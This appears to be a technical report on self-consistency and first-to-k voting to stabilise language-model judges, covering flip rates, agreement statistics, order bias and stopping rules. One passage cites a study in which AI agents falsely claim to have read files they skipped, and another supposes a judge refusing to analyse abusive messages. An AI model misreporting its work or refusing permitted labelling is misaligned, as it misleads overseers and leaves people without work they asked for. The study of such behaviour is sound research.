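# Self-consistency and first-to-k voting for stabilising the judgements of language models

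## How sampling several reasoning paths yields one answer

Self-consistency produces a single answer from a language model whose answers vary between runs. The user asks the model the same question several times, has it reason from scratch each time, and keeps the most common final answer. Researchers first used the method on arithmetic and commonsense problems, but people can also apply it to judgements about texts. First-to-k voting is a similar method that stops sampling as soon as one label has k votes.

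Suppose a customer asks a software company for help and receives this reply: "As I said, the export button is at the top of the page. Most people spot it straight away." An analyst asks a language model five times, with the same prompt, whether the reply is condescending. Four runs end in yes and one ends in no. Self-consistency returns the majority answer, yes, and the analyst has no record of the one no unless they keep the counts.

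A judge is a language model that labels, scores or compares texts against a stated criterion, which here is whether the reply is condescending. A call is one independent run of the judge on one item, and each call that produces a usable label counts as one vote.

### Why one question gets two answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The spread of the draw depends on a setting called temperature, $T$:

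$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2.

Greedy decoding, which is what temperature 0 means in practice, always takes the most probable token. It should give the same text on every run, but on commercial services the output still varies slightly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two OpenAI models as judges at temperatures 1 and 0, and found that temperature 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Possible causes include how the provider batches requests and rounding in the computation. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports less inconsistency. Twelve judge models evaluated the same datasets five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs was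 at least 95.54% for every model and prompt.

Some models do not let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting and two other settings that restrict sampling to the likelier tokens. A user in the *GPT-5 models* thread on OpenAI's developer forum posted an error message according to which GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. Anyone labelling texts with such a model cannot turn the randomness down and has to average over it instead.

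In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer, and every token of those steps is sampled, so randomness enters well before the label. In one call on the customer-service reply, the model might start by writing that the reply compares the customer unfavourably with "most people" and then answer yes, while in another it might start by writing that the reply clearly gives the button's location and then answer no. Later words tend to follow the direction set by the first few.

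For a fixed judge, prompt and settings, each item has a label distribution, which gives the probability that a call returns each label. The most probable label is called the modal label, and it may be incorrect. We can only estimate the distribution from the calls made so far, and five calls are weak evidence. Four yeses and one no are consistent with a judge that returns yes 80% of the time, but a judge equally likely to return yes or no would also split four to one, in either direction, in about 31% of sets of five calls.

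Repeated calls to a judge model often return different labels for the same item. Yagubyan made 50 calls on each of 29 pairs of replies, asking which was better, and on average 13.6% of the calls disagreed with the most common verdict for their pair. About three in ten pairs drew the same verdict every time, while a few split almost evenly. Yagubyan chose evenly matched pairs and shuffled which reply came first, so 13.6% probably overstates the disagreement that sampling alone would cause on an ordinary dataset. For judges that rate single replies on a numerical scale, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that at least a fifth of ratings differed from the most frequent one, over ten calls per reply and twelve judge models. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts changed when the same comparison of two closely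 matched models was run a second time.

Treating calls as independent draws from one distribution also assumes that the distribution does not change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on a public log in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. That model's weights were fixed, but a commercial provider may revise a model between batches of labels, and the old distribution then no longer applies.

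### Sampling paths and counting answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The usual practice at the time was to prompt a model for a chain of thought and decode it greedily. They kept the prompt but randomly sampled several reasoning paths instead of decoding a single greedy one.

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples that show reasoning before the answer.
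2. Draw $m$ outputs at random, each consisting of a reasoning path $r_i$ and a final answer $a_i$.
3. Extract the final answers and discard the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, the returned answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if output $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. For the customer-service reply the sum is 4 for yes and 1 for no. The literature calls this a majority vote, although with three or more possible answers the winner needs only more votes than each rival.

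Wang and colleagues extracted answers with a simple parser, which for arithmetic took the first number after the words "The answer is". Extraction needs care because outputs that match no permitted answer can distort the count. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, but exactly four once the analysis dropped responses that matched none of the options.

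Throwing the reasoning away has a justification in probability. What the user wants to know is how likely the model is to end in answer $a$ by any route, given the question $x$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

Two paths that reach yes by different arguments both add to the probability of yes. There are far too many possible paths to list, but sampling makes this unnecessary. Each call draws one pair $(r_i, a_i)$ with the probability the model gives to that pair, so the chance that a call ends in $a$ equals the total probability of all pairs with answer $a$. The share of calls that end in $a$ is an unbiased estimate of that total.

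Each sampled path gets one vote, however likely it is. Likely paths already turn up more often in the sample, so multiplying each vote by its path's probability counts the probability twice. Wang and colleagues tried this weighting with Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and accuracy was 59.9%, against 74.4% for plain counting. When they corrected the probabilities for output length, the weighted vote reached 74.1%, because the corrected values hardly differed from one output to another.

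Greedy decoding chooses the most likely token at every step, but the resulting path can end in an answer that is not the most common one among sampled paths. In one of their examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out the distance between the stops. PaLM-540B's greedy path subtracted 20 from 60 and got 40. One sampled path computed 60 − 20 − 15, while another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25. Voting combines all the sampled paths that reach the same answer, whereas greedy decoding follows only one path. A judge at temperature 0 may therefore consistently return a label that most of its sampled paths would not have reached.

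Wang and colleagues tested the method on UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), PaLM (540 billion) and two versions of GPT-3. The tasks covered arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbolic puzzles such as joining the last letters of words. The researchers drew 40 outputs per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, PaLM rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with self-consistency, and the stronger GPT-3 version rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, the weakest model, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains on commonsense questions were mostly smaller. PaLM rose from 79.0% to 80.7% on one benchmark and from 75.3% to 81.6% on another.

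Tests of whether one sentence follows from another are closer to a judge's work, because the model assigns one of a few labels. On one of these tests, e-SNLI, self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 81.0% to 88.4%.

Accuracy rises quickly as the first few paths are added, then levels off. Wang and colleagues measured it at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 paths. Forty did best, but they advised users to start with 5 or 10, which in most cases gave most of the gain. On a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sampled path and 24.9% with five. The sampled scores varied by about two and a half points between runs.

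### The method in 2026

The models in those experiments are long out of date, and a current model is unlikely to gain 18 points on the same kind of problem. Althoubi compared voting over eight samples with taking a single sample on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Voting added 1.1 percentage points for models that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which already solved about 95% of the problems with one sample. It added 3.5 points for models that did not reason at length. Most of that difference arose because the second group had more errors to correct, since voting corrected about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

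The method is still a default. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes it as the most widely used way to choose among answers sampled in parallel. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) agrees that it is among the most widely used, but disputes the common belief that it is always safe. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers methods that use extra computation when answering, recommends voting where the set of answers is stable and a rule can tell when two answers match. Fixed labels such as yes and no meet both conditions.

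Plain vote counting has also held up against more elaborate schemes. Several later methods give more weight to votes in which the model appears more confident, judged, for instance, by its token probabilities. Althoubi compared seven such methods with the simple vote across eight models and five benchmarks, a total of 280 combinations, and none did better after correction for the number of comparisons. The benchmarks covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they do not settle whether weighting helps when models act as judges, but the results do put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to weight the votes.

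### What more calls estimate

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-consistency as a Monte Carlo estimator, which uses repeated random draws to estimate the model's distribution over answers. As the number of calls grows, the vote shares approach that distribution, and the vote settles on the model's most probable answer.

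How quickly it settles depends on how far the modal label is ahead. For a criterion with two labels and an odd number of independent calls, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the vote returns the modal label:

| Modal label's share of the label distribution | 1 call | 5 calls | 11 calls | 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 75% | 85% |
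| 55% | 55% | 59% | 63% | 69% |

With any number of labels, a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) applies. Let $\gamma$ be the margin between the probabilities of the modal label and the runner-up, $K$ the number of calls and $L$ the number of possible labels. The vote then returns the modal label with probability at least

$$1 - (L-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

The bound is cautious. For the 80/20 item, it gives 17 calls to guarantee 95%, while the exact calculation gives 7. The bound is useful because it shows that the number of calls needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the calls. At 55/45, even the exact figure for 95% is around 270 calls, which few people would pay for on a single item.

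Drawing more samples does not change which answer the model is most likely to give. Bay and Yearick show that, as samples accumulate, the accuracy of the vote on a problem tends to 1 if the most common answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. They found the resulting plateau in real logs. With 10,000 samples per GSM8K problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least one sample was correct for nearly every problem, yet the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%. On MATH-500 with a much smaller Llama model, accuracy stayed at 45% from about 64 samples on.

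*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, states that accuracy rises monotonically with the number of samples. This can be true only for items where the judge's most common answer is right. If the customer-service reply is not condescending and the judge answers yes 80% of the time, the first row of the table gives error rates, and voting over eleven calls raises the chance of a wrong label from 80% to 99%.

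Changing the sampling settings changes the distribution that the calls estimate. Li and colleagues varied the temperature on mathematical problems and added samples until the vote stopped improving. Higher temperatures made single samples less accurate but the final vote more accurate, and the best result was often near temperature 1. Lower temperatures did better with few samples, because fewer samples are needed to find the most likely answer when the distribution is concentrated. Vote shares collected from a judge at one temperature therefore do not describe the same judge at another.

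### Where judging departs from arithmetic

Wang and colleagues chose the most common answer because they hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree with each other. When that is so, the right answer can win with a minority of the votes. In the MATH-500 log that Bay and Yearick used, the small Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45% because the wrong answers were split. With a yes-or-no criterion, all mistaken judgements give the same label, so the correct label must make up more than half of the label distribution to win.

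The larger difference is in what counts as correct. Henry rides 25 miles between his stops however one does the subtraction, so a path that ends in 40 contains an identifiable error. Whether the customer-service reply is condescending depends partly on what the word means, and a careful labeller could adopt either of two readings. On the looser reading, wording that implies the listener is slow is enough, so "most people spot it straight away" qualifies. On the stricter reading, the reply must have an air of superiority, which a terse, factual, slightly impatient reply may lack.

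Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that rating tasks with more than one correct rating are very common. For example, people can reasonably disagree about how much length adds to a reply's helpfulness, or whether a remark is toxic outside the culture it came from.

Human labellers also disagree about what counts as condescending. The two main annotators of *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), a dataset of patronising language about vulnerable groups, reached a kappa of 0.41, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.61 when paragraphs that either annotator had marked as borderline were excluded. Two annotators for *TalkDown* (2019), a corpus that presents remarks in their context, reached 0.73 on a three-point scale. The texts and scales differ too much for a direct comparison,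 but people evidently share a core meaning of the word and disagree about borderline cases. On a borderline item, a four-to-one vote may record how often the judge happened to use each reading, and further calls would only measure that proportion more precisely.

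## Measuring how unstable a judge is before adding votes

Extra votes help only where a judge's labels vary between calls, and how much they vary depends on the judge, the criterion and the texts. Anyone planning to vote can measure this in a pilot by labelling a sample of the items several times each and counting the disagreements. For the customer-service replies, a reasonable pilot would be 200 replies with ten calls on each. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, used the same sample size and number of calls to check its judge, GPT-4o mini.

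### Running the pilot

1. Draw items at random from the dataset that needs labels.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting at the values planned for the real run.
3. Make the same number of calls on every item, with identical input and a fresh conversation each time. Turn off response caching, which would return a stored answer instead of a new one.
4. Record every label and its reasoning, along with any output that contains no usable label.
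5. Count the labels for each item, and look at how the counts are spread across items before averaging anything.

A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare label to measure its stability well. If 3% of replies are condescending, 200 random replies include only about six of them. The analyst can draw another 50 from replies that a first pass labelled condescending, and average the two groups separately.

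With a fixed budget, testing more items usually gives a more precise estimate of a judge's instability than making more calls per item. Yagubyan's pilot used 50 calls on each of 29 pairs of replies, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate ran from 7.7% to 19.4%. With 200 pairs that varied to the same degree, the interval would shrink to about two percentage points either side of the mean.

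Each item still needs enough calls to reveal a minority label. If a judge returns the minority label on a quarter of its calls, ten calls will all give the same label about 6% of the time, and three calls will do so 44% of the time.

### Flip rate and entropy

The flip rate is the share of calls on an item that do not return its most common label. If $n_a$ of the $N$ calls return label $a$, then

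$$f = 1 - \frac{\max_a n_a}{N}$$

Eight yeses and two noes give a flip rate of 20%. As the number of calls grows, the flip rate $f$ approaches $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely label.

Pilots with few calls per item underestimate the flip rate, because chance usually puts one label ahead. If the judge is equally likely to return yes or no on an item, the true flip rate is 50%, but the observed rate averages 25% with three calls, 38% with ten and 44% with fifty. Flip rates from pilots with different numbers of calls per item are therefore not directly comparable.

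The share of pairs of calls that disagree does not have this fault. For two labels it is

$$d = \frac{n_{\text{yes}}\, n_{\text{no}}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

and its expected value is $2p(1-p)$ however many calls the pilot makes. Eight yeses and two noes give 16 disagreeing pairs out of 45, or 36%.

This is also the better estimate of how many labels would change if someone reran the judge. Yagubyan takes the mean flip rate of 13.6% to mean that about one verdict in seven would change. That is the lowest possible figure, and it holds only if all the disagreement comes from a few pairs of replies on which the verdicts split evenly. If every pair had the same flip rate, up to a quarter of verdicts would change.

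Entropy measures how widely the labels are spread:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of calls that return label $a$. With two labels it runs from 0 bits, when all calls agree, to 1 bit for an even split, and it ranks items in the same order as the flip rate. It becomes useful with three or more labels. Ten calls that split 6–4–0 and ten that split 6–2–2 both have a flip rate of 40%, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

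### Why a rare label makes agreement look high

Suppose a judge ignores the text and answers yes at random on 5% of calls. Two calls on the same item both return no 90.25% of the time and both return yes 0.25% of the time, so they agree on 90.5% of items. The flip rate is only 5%, yet the labels carry no information. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to show that 90% observed agreement can be worse than chance.

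Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$, which is the average of $d$ over all items, with the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if someone shuffled all the labels among the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = 2q(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the share of yes among all the labels in the pilot. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the random judge scores 0. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. If two calls agree on 95% of items, alpha is 0.90 when yes and no are equally common, but 0.47 when yes makes up 5% of labels.

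Alpha has a weakness of its own. Write $\theta_i$ for the probability that a call on item $i$ returns yes. In a large pilot,

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_i)}{q(1-q)}$$

so alpha depends on how much the items differ from each other as well as on the judge. Take a judge that returns the modal label 90% of the time on every item. If yes is the modal label for half the items, alpha is 0.64. If yes is the modal label for a tenth of them, alpha is 0.39, although each call is exactly as noisy as before.

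*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated the effect on a related coefficient for yes-or-no checklists. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the scored answers differed in quality. A low alpha therefore does not show that a judge is noisy, and reports of alpha should also include the flip rate and the share of each label.

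### What agreement voting can buy

Once votes are added, "agreement" can mean two things, and they behave differently. Suppose that one call returns the modal label with probability $p$, and that the whole voting procedure returns it with probability $P$. With two labels, fresh-sample agreement, the chance that the voted label matches one new call, is

$$F = Pp + (1-P)(1-p) = p - (1-P)(2p-1)$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, the subtracted term is never negative, so $F$ cannot exceed $p$. Adding votes on the other side of the comparison does not make the new call any less noisy.

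Rerun agreement is the chance that two independent runs of the voting procedure return the same label:

$$R = P^2 + (1-P)^2$$

This does approach 100% as votes accumulate, unless the two labels are exactly tied.

| Modal label's probability $p$ | Fresh-sample agreement, 1 / 5 / 11 calls | Rerun agreement, 1 / 5 / 11 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% / 89% / 90% | 82% / 98% / 99.9% |
| 80% | 68% / 77% / 79% | 68% / 89% / 98% |
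| 60% | 52% / 54% / 55% | 52% / 57% / 63% |

A claim that labels are reproducible means little unless the reader knows which comparison produced the number. If an analyst compares voted labels with new single calls, agreement stops rising as votes are added, and the analyst may conclude that the extra votes were wasted, even though repeating the whole vote on the same items could give 98% agreement.

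For a dataset, both quantities have to be computed for each item and then averaged, because the mean flip rate is not enough. For example, two pilots could both have a mean flip rate of 15%. If every item in the first flips 15% of the time, rerun agreement for five-call votes is 95%. If half the items in the second never flip and the other half flip 30% of the time, it is 86%.

With ten pilot calls per item, the analyst can estimate rerun agreement directly by comparing the majority of the first five labels with the majority of the last five and counting how often the two match. This is safer than putting the observed shares into the formulas, because ten calls on an evenly split item show an average majority of 62 to 38, which makes voting look more effective than it is.

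### How much judges vary

Yagubyan's mean of 13.6% comes from a lopsided distribution. The median flip rate was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 pairs of replies.

Yagubyan then drew random subsets of the 50 verdicts on each pair to see how many calls a majority vote needs to match the majority of all 50 verdicts. One call matched 86.6% of the time. On average, about three calls were enough for 90% and 11 for 95%. But few pairs were close to the average, so 11 calls per pair would have been too many for about half of them and too few for the rest. The 14 pairs with flip rates below 10% needed only three calls to reach 95%. The other 15 pairs needed 15 calls to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

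A more concrete criterion gave much steadier labels. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked AI agents to review sets of files. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's report and a record of the files the agent had opened. If the agent had left files unread, the judge decided whether it had admitted this, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

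Smyth and colleagues repeated each of 774 such judgements eight times on identical input. All eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases, and the mean flip rate was 2.3%. The flip rate averaged about 26% in the other 69 cases, so the instability was again concentrated in a few items. Of these contested cases, 43 lay on the boundary between a false claim and a gap left unmentioned, where a report's wording can be hardest to interpret.

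Haldar and Hockenmaier found much less stability in three open-weight models. They ran each judge three times at a temperature of 0.6 on several tasks. These included SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, and MT-Bench, where it chooses the better of two conversations or declares a tie.

| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
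| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-32B, the steadiest of the three on both tasks, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations, so two of its runs disagreed on average on at least 26% of them. The comparable figure for the overclaiming judge is between 2% and 5%.

The judges' consistency varied by criterion even when the texts stayed the same. When these judges rated news summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had very low alphas on fluency. Perhaps they had no stable standard for fluency. Or most of the summaries may have been about equally fluent, which would lower alpha even if the ratings seldom changed. Flip rates would help to separate the two explanations.

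Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also used MT-Bench, with 17 judges at temperature 0, and obtained alphas between 0.89 and 0.99. They suppressed the models' reasoning, and most of their models were newer. The two studies differ in so many respects that the gap has no single explanation, but it shows that a benchmark has no fixed level of instability that a new user could look up.

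The same model can score differently on different tasks. Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, where each pair has one objectively correct answer and is often hard to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.988 on MT-Bench to 0.915 on JudgeBench, and GLM-5 fell from 0.934 to 0.840. Claude Opus 4.6 rose slightly, from 0.958 to 0.974.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

Lowering the temperature removes much of the variation without the extra model calls that voting needs. In Yagubyan's test, temperature 0 cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still gave varying verdicts on seven of the 29 pairs, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

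In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines traced the remaining variation to how servers batch requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server batches requests that arrive together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so two identical requests can produce slightly different token probabilities.

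If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word. Horace He sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

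Numerical variation should affect borderline items most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several kinds of chip and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge that reasons before answering generates hundreds of tokens, and at any of them the leading candidates may be nearly tied.

He's team rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. People who run an open model on their own machines can choose the slower version, but customers of a commercial service generally cannot.

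Repeating greedy decoding at temperature 0 does not show which labels other paths would have reached, so identical outputs would not show that the judgement is stable. A pilot at temperature 0 measures numerical noise and cannot replace a pilot at the temperature planned for voting.

### Stable labels that depend on the order

Repeating a call with identical input cannot reveal a preference that affects every call in the same way. When a judge compares two answers, the obvious one to check for is a preference for the first or the second answer. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times in both orders and counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict.

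| Judge | MT-Bench: alpha between runs | MT-Bench: verdicts changed by swapping | JudgeBench: alpha between runs | JudgeBench: verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
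| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |
| Mean of 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, but its MT-Bench verdicts also depended the most on the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed more than a third of its verdicts. Testing it only with repeated calls would not have revealed this problem. For a less repeatable judge such as MiniMax M2.7, some of the changes after swapping are probably variation between runs.

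Voting with the answers in a fixed order makes this problem harder to see. If a judge picks the first answer 95% of the time, whichever answer that is, five votes will return the first answer almost every time, and rerun agreement will be nearly perfect. If half the calls use each order, the votes will split about evenly, showing that the judge has no real preference between the two answers. For a judge that labels single texts, the pilot can instead reverse the order of the permitted labels in the prompt.

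### Deciding what the pilot calls for

When repeated calls all agree on almost every item and the mean flip rate is around 2%, as with the overclaiming judge, one call per item is enough for most purposes. The money saved is better spent comparing the judge's labels with human labels, because a judge can repeat the same mistake on every call. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was stable, giving identical scores in three runs at temperature 0 on 94% of items, but its agreement with a second judge had an alpha of only 0.63.

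Voting is the right remedy when a fair number of items are contested but most of them have a clear majority verdict, with flip rates of perhaps 10% to 30%. The minority verdicts should also look like slips, such as overlooking a sentence in the reply. On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority of three runs beat the average single run for all three judges, by 1.2 to 2.5 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels). Turning sampling off gave slightly lower accuracy than a single sampled run, though the differences were within the usual variation between runs.

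If swapping the answers changes many verdicts, the analyst should split the calls on each item evenly between the two orders, whatever the flip rate. This requires no extra calls if the analyst already plans to make several.

Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt is harder to fix. Yagubyan paraphrased the original prompt and tried both versions on ten pairs of replies, with 20 calls per prompt from each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Zhu points out that repeated calls with one prompt measure only sampling noise, so a pilot has to vary the wording to detect this sensitivity. Running a paraphrase on a few dozen of the pilot items is usually enough to reveal a serious problem. If the majority label changes with the paraphrase, more votes under either wording would only make that wording's answer more consistent.

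If many items are near an even split, it is worth reading the judge's reasoning before adding votes, because at 60/40, going from one call to eleven raises rerun agreement only from 52% to 63%. Suppose the judge labels the customer-service reply condescending when it counts any hint that the customer is slow, but not when it requires an air of superiority. The criterion then needs a sentence specifying which reading applies. Revising the prompt changes the label distribution, so the new prompt needs its own pilot, preferably on replies that the analyst did not use when rewriting it.

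## The first-to-k rule: procedure, accuracy and cost

A vote with a fixed number of calls often continues after one label has won. If the first three of five calls on the customer-service reply return yes, the last two cannot change the outcome, but the analyst still pays for them. First-to-k voting stops as soon as one label has k votes. With k = 3, it stops after three calls if they all return yes, and after four if they return yes, no, yes, yes.

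### The procedure

1. Choose k and a cap, the largest number of calls allowed for one item.
2. Call the judge on the item in a fresh conversation, with the same prompt and settings every time.
3. Look for exactly one permitted label in the output. If there is none, or more than one, record the output as invalid. It uses up a call but casts no vote.
4. Otherwise add a vote to that label. If the label now has k votes, return it and stop.
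5. If the number of calls has reached the cap, stop and mark the item as undecided. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With two labels, first-to-3 never needs more than five valid votes, because four votes without a winner must have split two–two, and the fifth breaks the tie. For any k the limit is 2k − 1. A higher cap only leaves room for invalid outputs, so a cap of seven with k = 3 allows for two. With a lower cap, voting can stop before either label has k votes. If the cap were four with k = 3, 15% of items with an 80/20 label distribution would end at two–two, as would 35% of items at 60/40.

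A person should review each undecided item, whether the vote was split or the model returned a string of invalid outputs. If every item must have a label, the analyst can assign the leading label, flag the item, and break ties at random. Always resolving ties as "yes" would make "yes" look more common than it is.

Invalid outputs are rare with most judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested four small open models on three benchmarks, and its parser found a verdict for at least 92% of items in all but one case. For Llama 3.1 8B on the LLMBar benchmark, it found a verdict for only 54%, even after the researchers revised the prompt. If $v$ is the probability that a call gives a valid label, the average number of calls is the average number of votes divided by $v$. On an 80/20 item, a first-to-3 vote takes an average of 3.6 calls if every label is valid, and 6.7 if $v = 0.54$.

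*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) retries a failed or invalid judgement, up to three attempts, and keeps one valid label from each judge. In this report's terms, this is first-to-1 with a cap of three attempts.

Discarding an invalid output and sampling again can be better than repairing it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve a puzzle of more than a million moves, with a vote on every move. When they discarded badly formatted outputs instead of repairing them, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves. They think this is because a model that gets the format wrong has often become confused earlier in its reasoning.

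A further risk with judges is that invalid outputs may be more common for one label than for another. For example, a judge asked whether messages are abusive might sometimes refuse to analyse the worst ones. Those refusals would mostly have been yes votes, so the remaining votes would be biased towards no. Reading a few dozen invalid outputs from the pilot should show whether this is happening.

### Why two labels make it equivalent to a longer vote

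First-to-k voting between two labels always returns the label that a majority of 2k − 1 valid votes would have returned. If the analyst ignored the stopping rule and made all 2k − 1 calls, the label that first reached k votes would still have at least k, leaving at most k − 1 for the other. First-to-2 therefore matches the best of three, and first-to-3 matches the best of five. This follows from counting alone, so it holds even if the calls are not independent.

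*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) derives the earliest point at which the remaining calls can no longer change the winner of a fixed-size vote. With two labels and 2k − 1 calls, that point is when a label receives its k-th vote, which is when the first-to-k rule stops. Any rule that stops sooner will sometimes return a different answer from the fixed-size vote.

Li and Li also showed that a rule of this kind can never save more than half the calls. For large votes, the share of calls it uses approaches

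$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is again the modal label's margin over the runner-up. An 80/20 item has a margin of 0.6, so a very large vote would use 62.5% of its calls. First-to-3 uses 73% of five calls on the same item. When they replayed stored 16-call votes on multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, stopping at the earliest safe moment saved 28% to 30% of the calls and changed none of the answers.

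Researchers who test voting with judges often fix the number of votes instead. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) used a judge to decide whether transcripts meant the same thing, and compared a single round of judging with majority votes over three, five and seven rounds. Three rounds raised the correlation with human scores from 0.8543 to 0.8628, while five did worse than three over the whole validation set. For a yes-or-no decision, first-to-2 would have returned the same labels as three rounds while skipping the third whenever the first two agreed.

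### More than two labels

With $L$ possible labels, every label can collect k − 1 votes before any of them wins, and the next vote must then produce a winner. The rule therefore needs at most

$$L(k-1)+1$$

valid votes. For first-to-3 that means seven votes with three labels and 11 on a five-point scale. Few items would need so many, but a cap meant to catch only invalid outputs has to be higher than this.

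First-to-k can also return a different result from a fixed-size vote. Suppose a judge rates how condescending a reply is from 1 to 5, and the first five calls return 3, 4, 3, 2 and 5. A five-call vote returns 3, which has two votes. First-to-3 continues sampling, and returns 4 if the next two calls are both 4.

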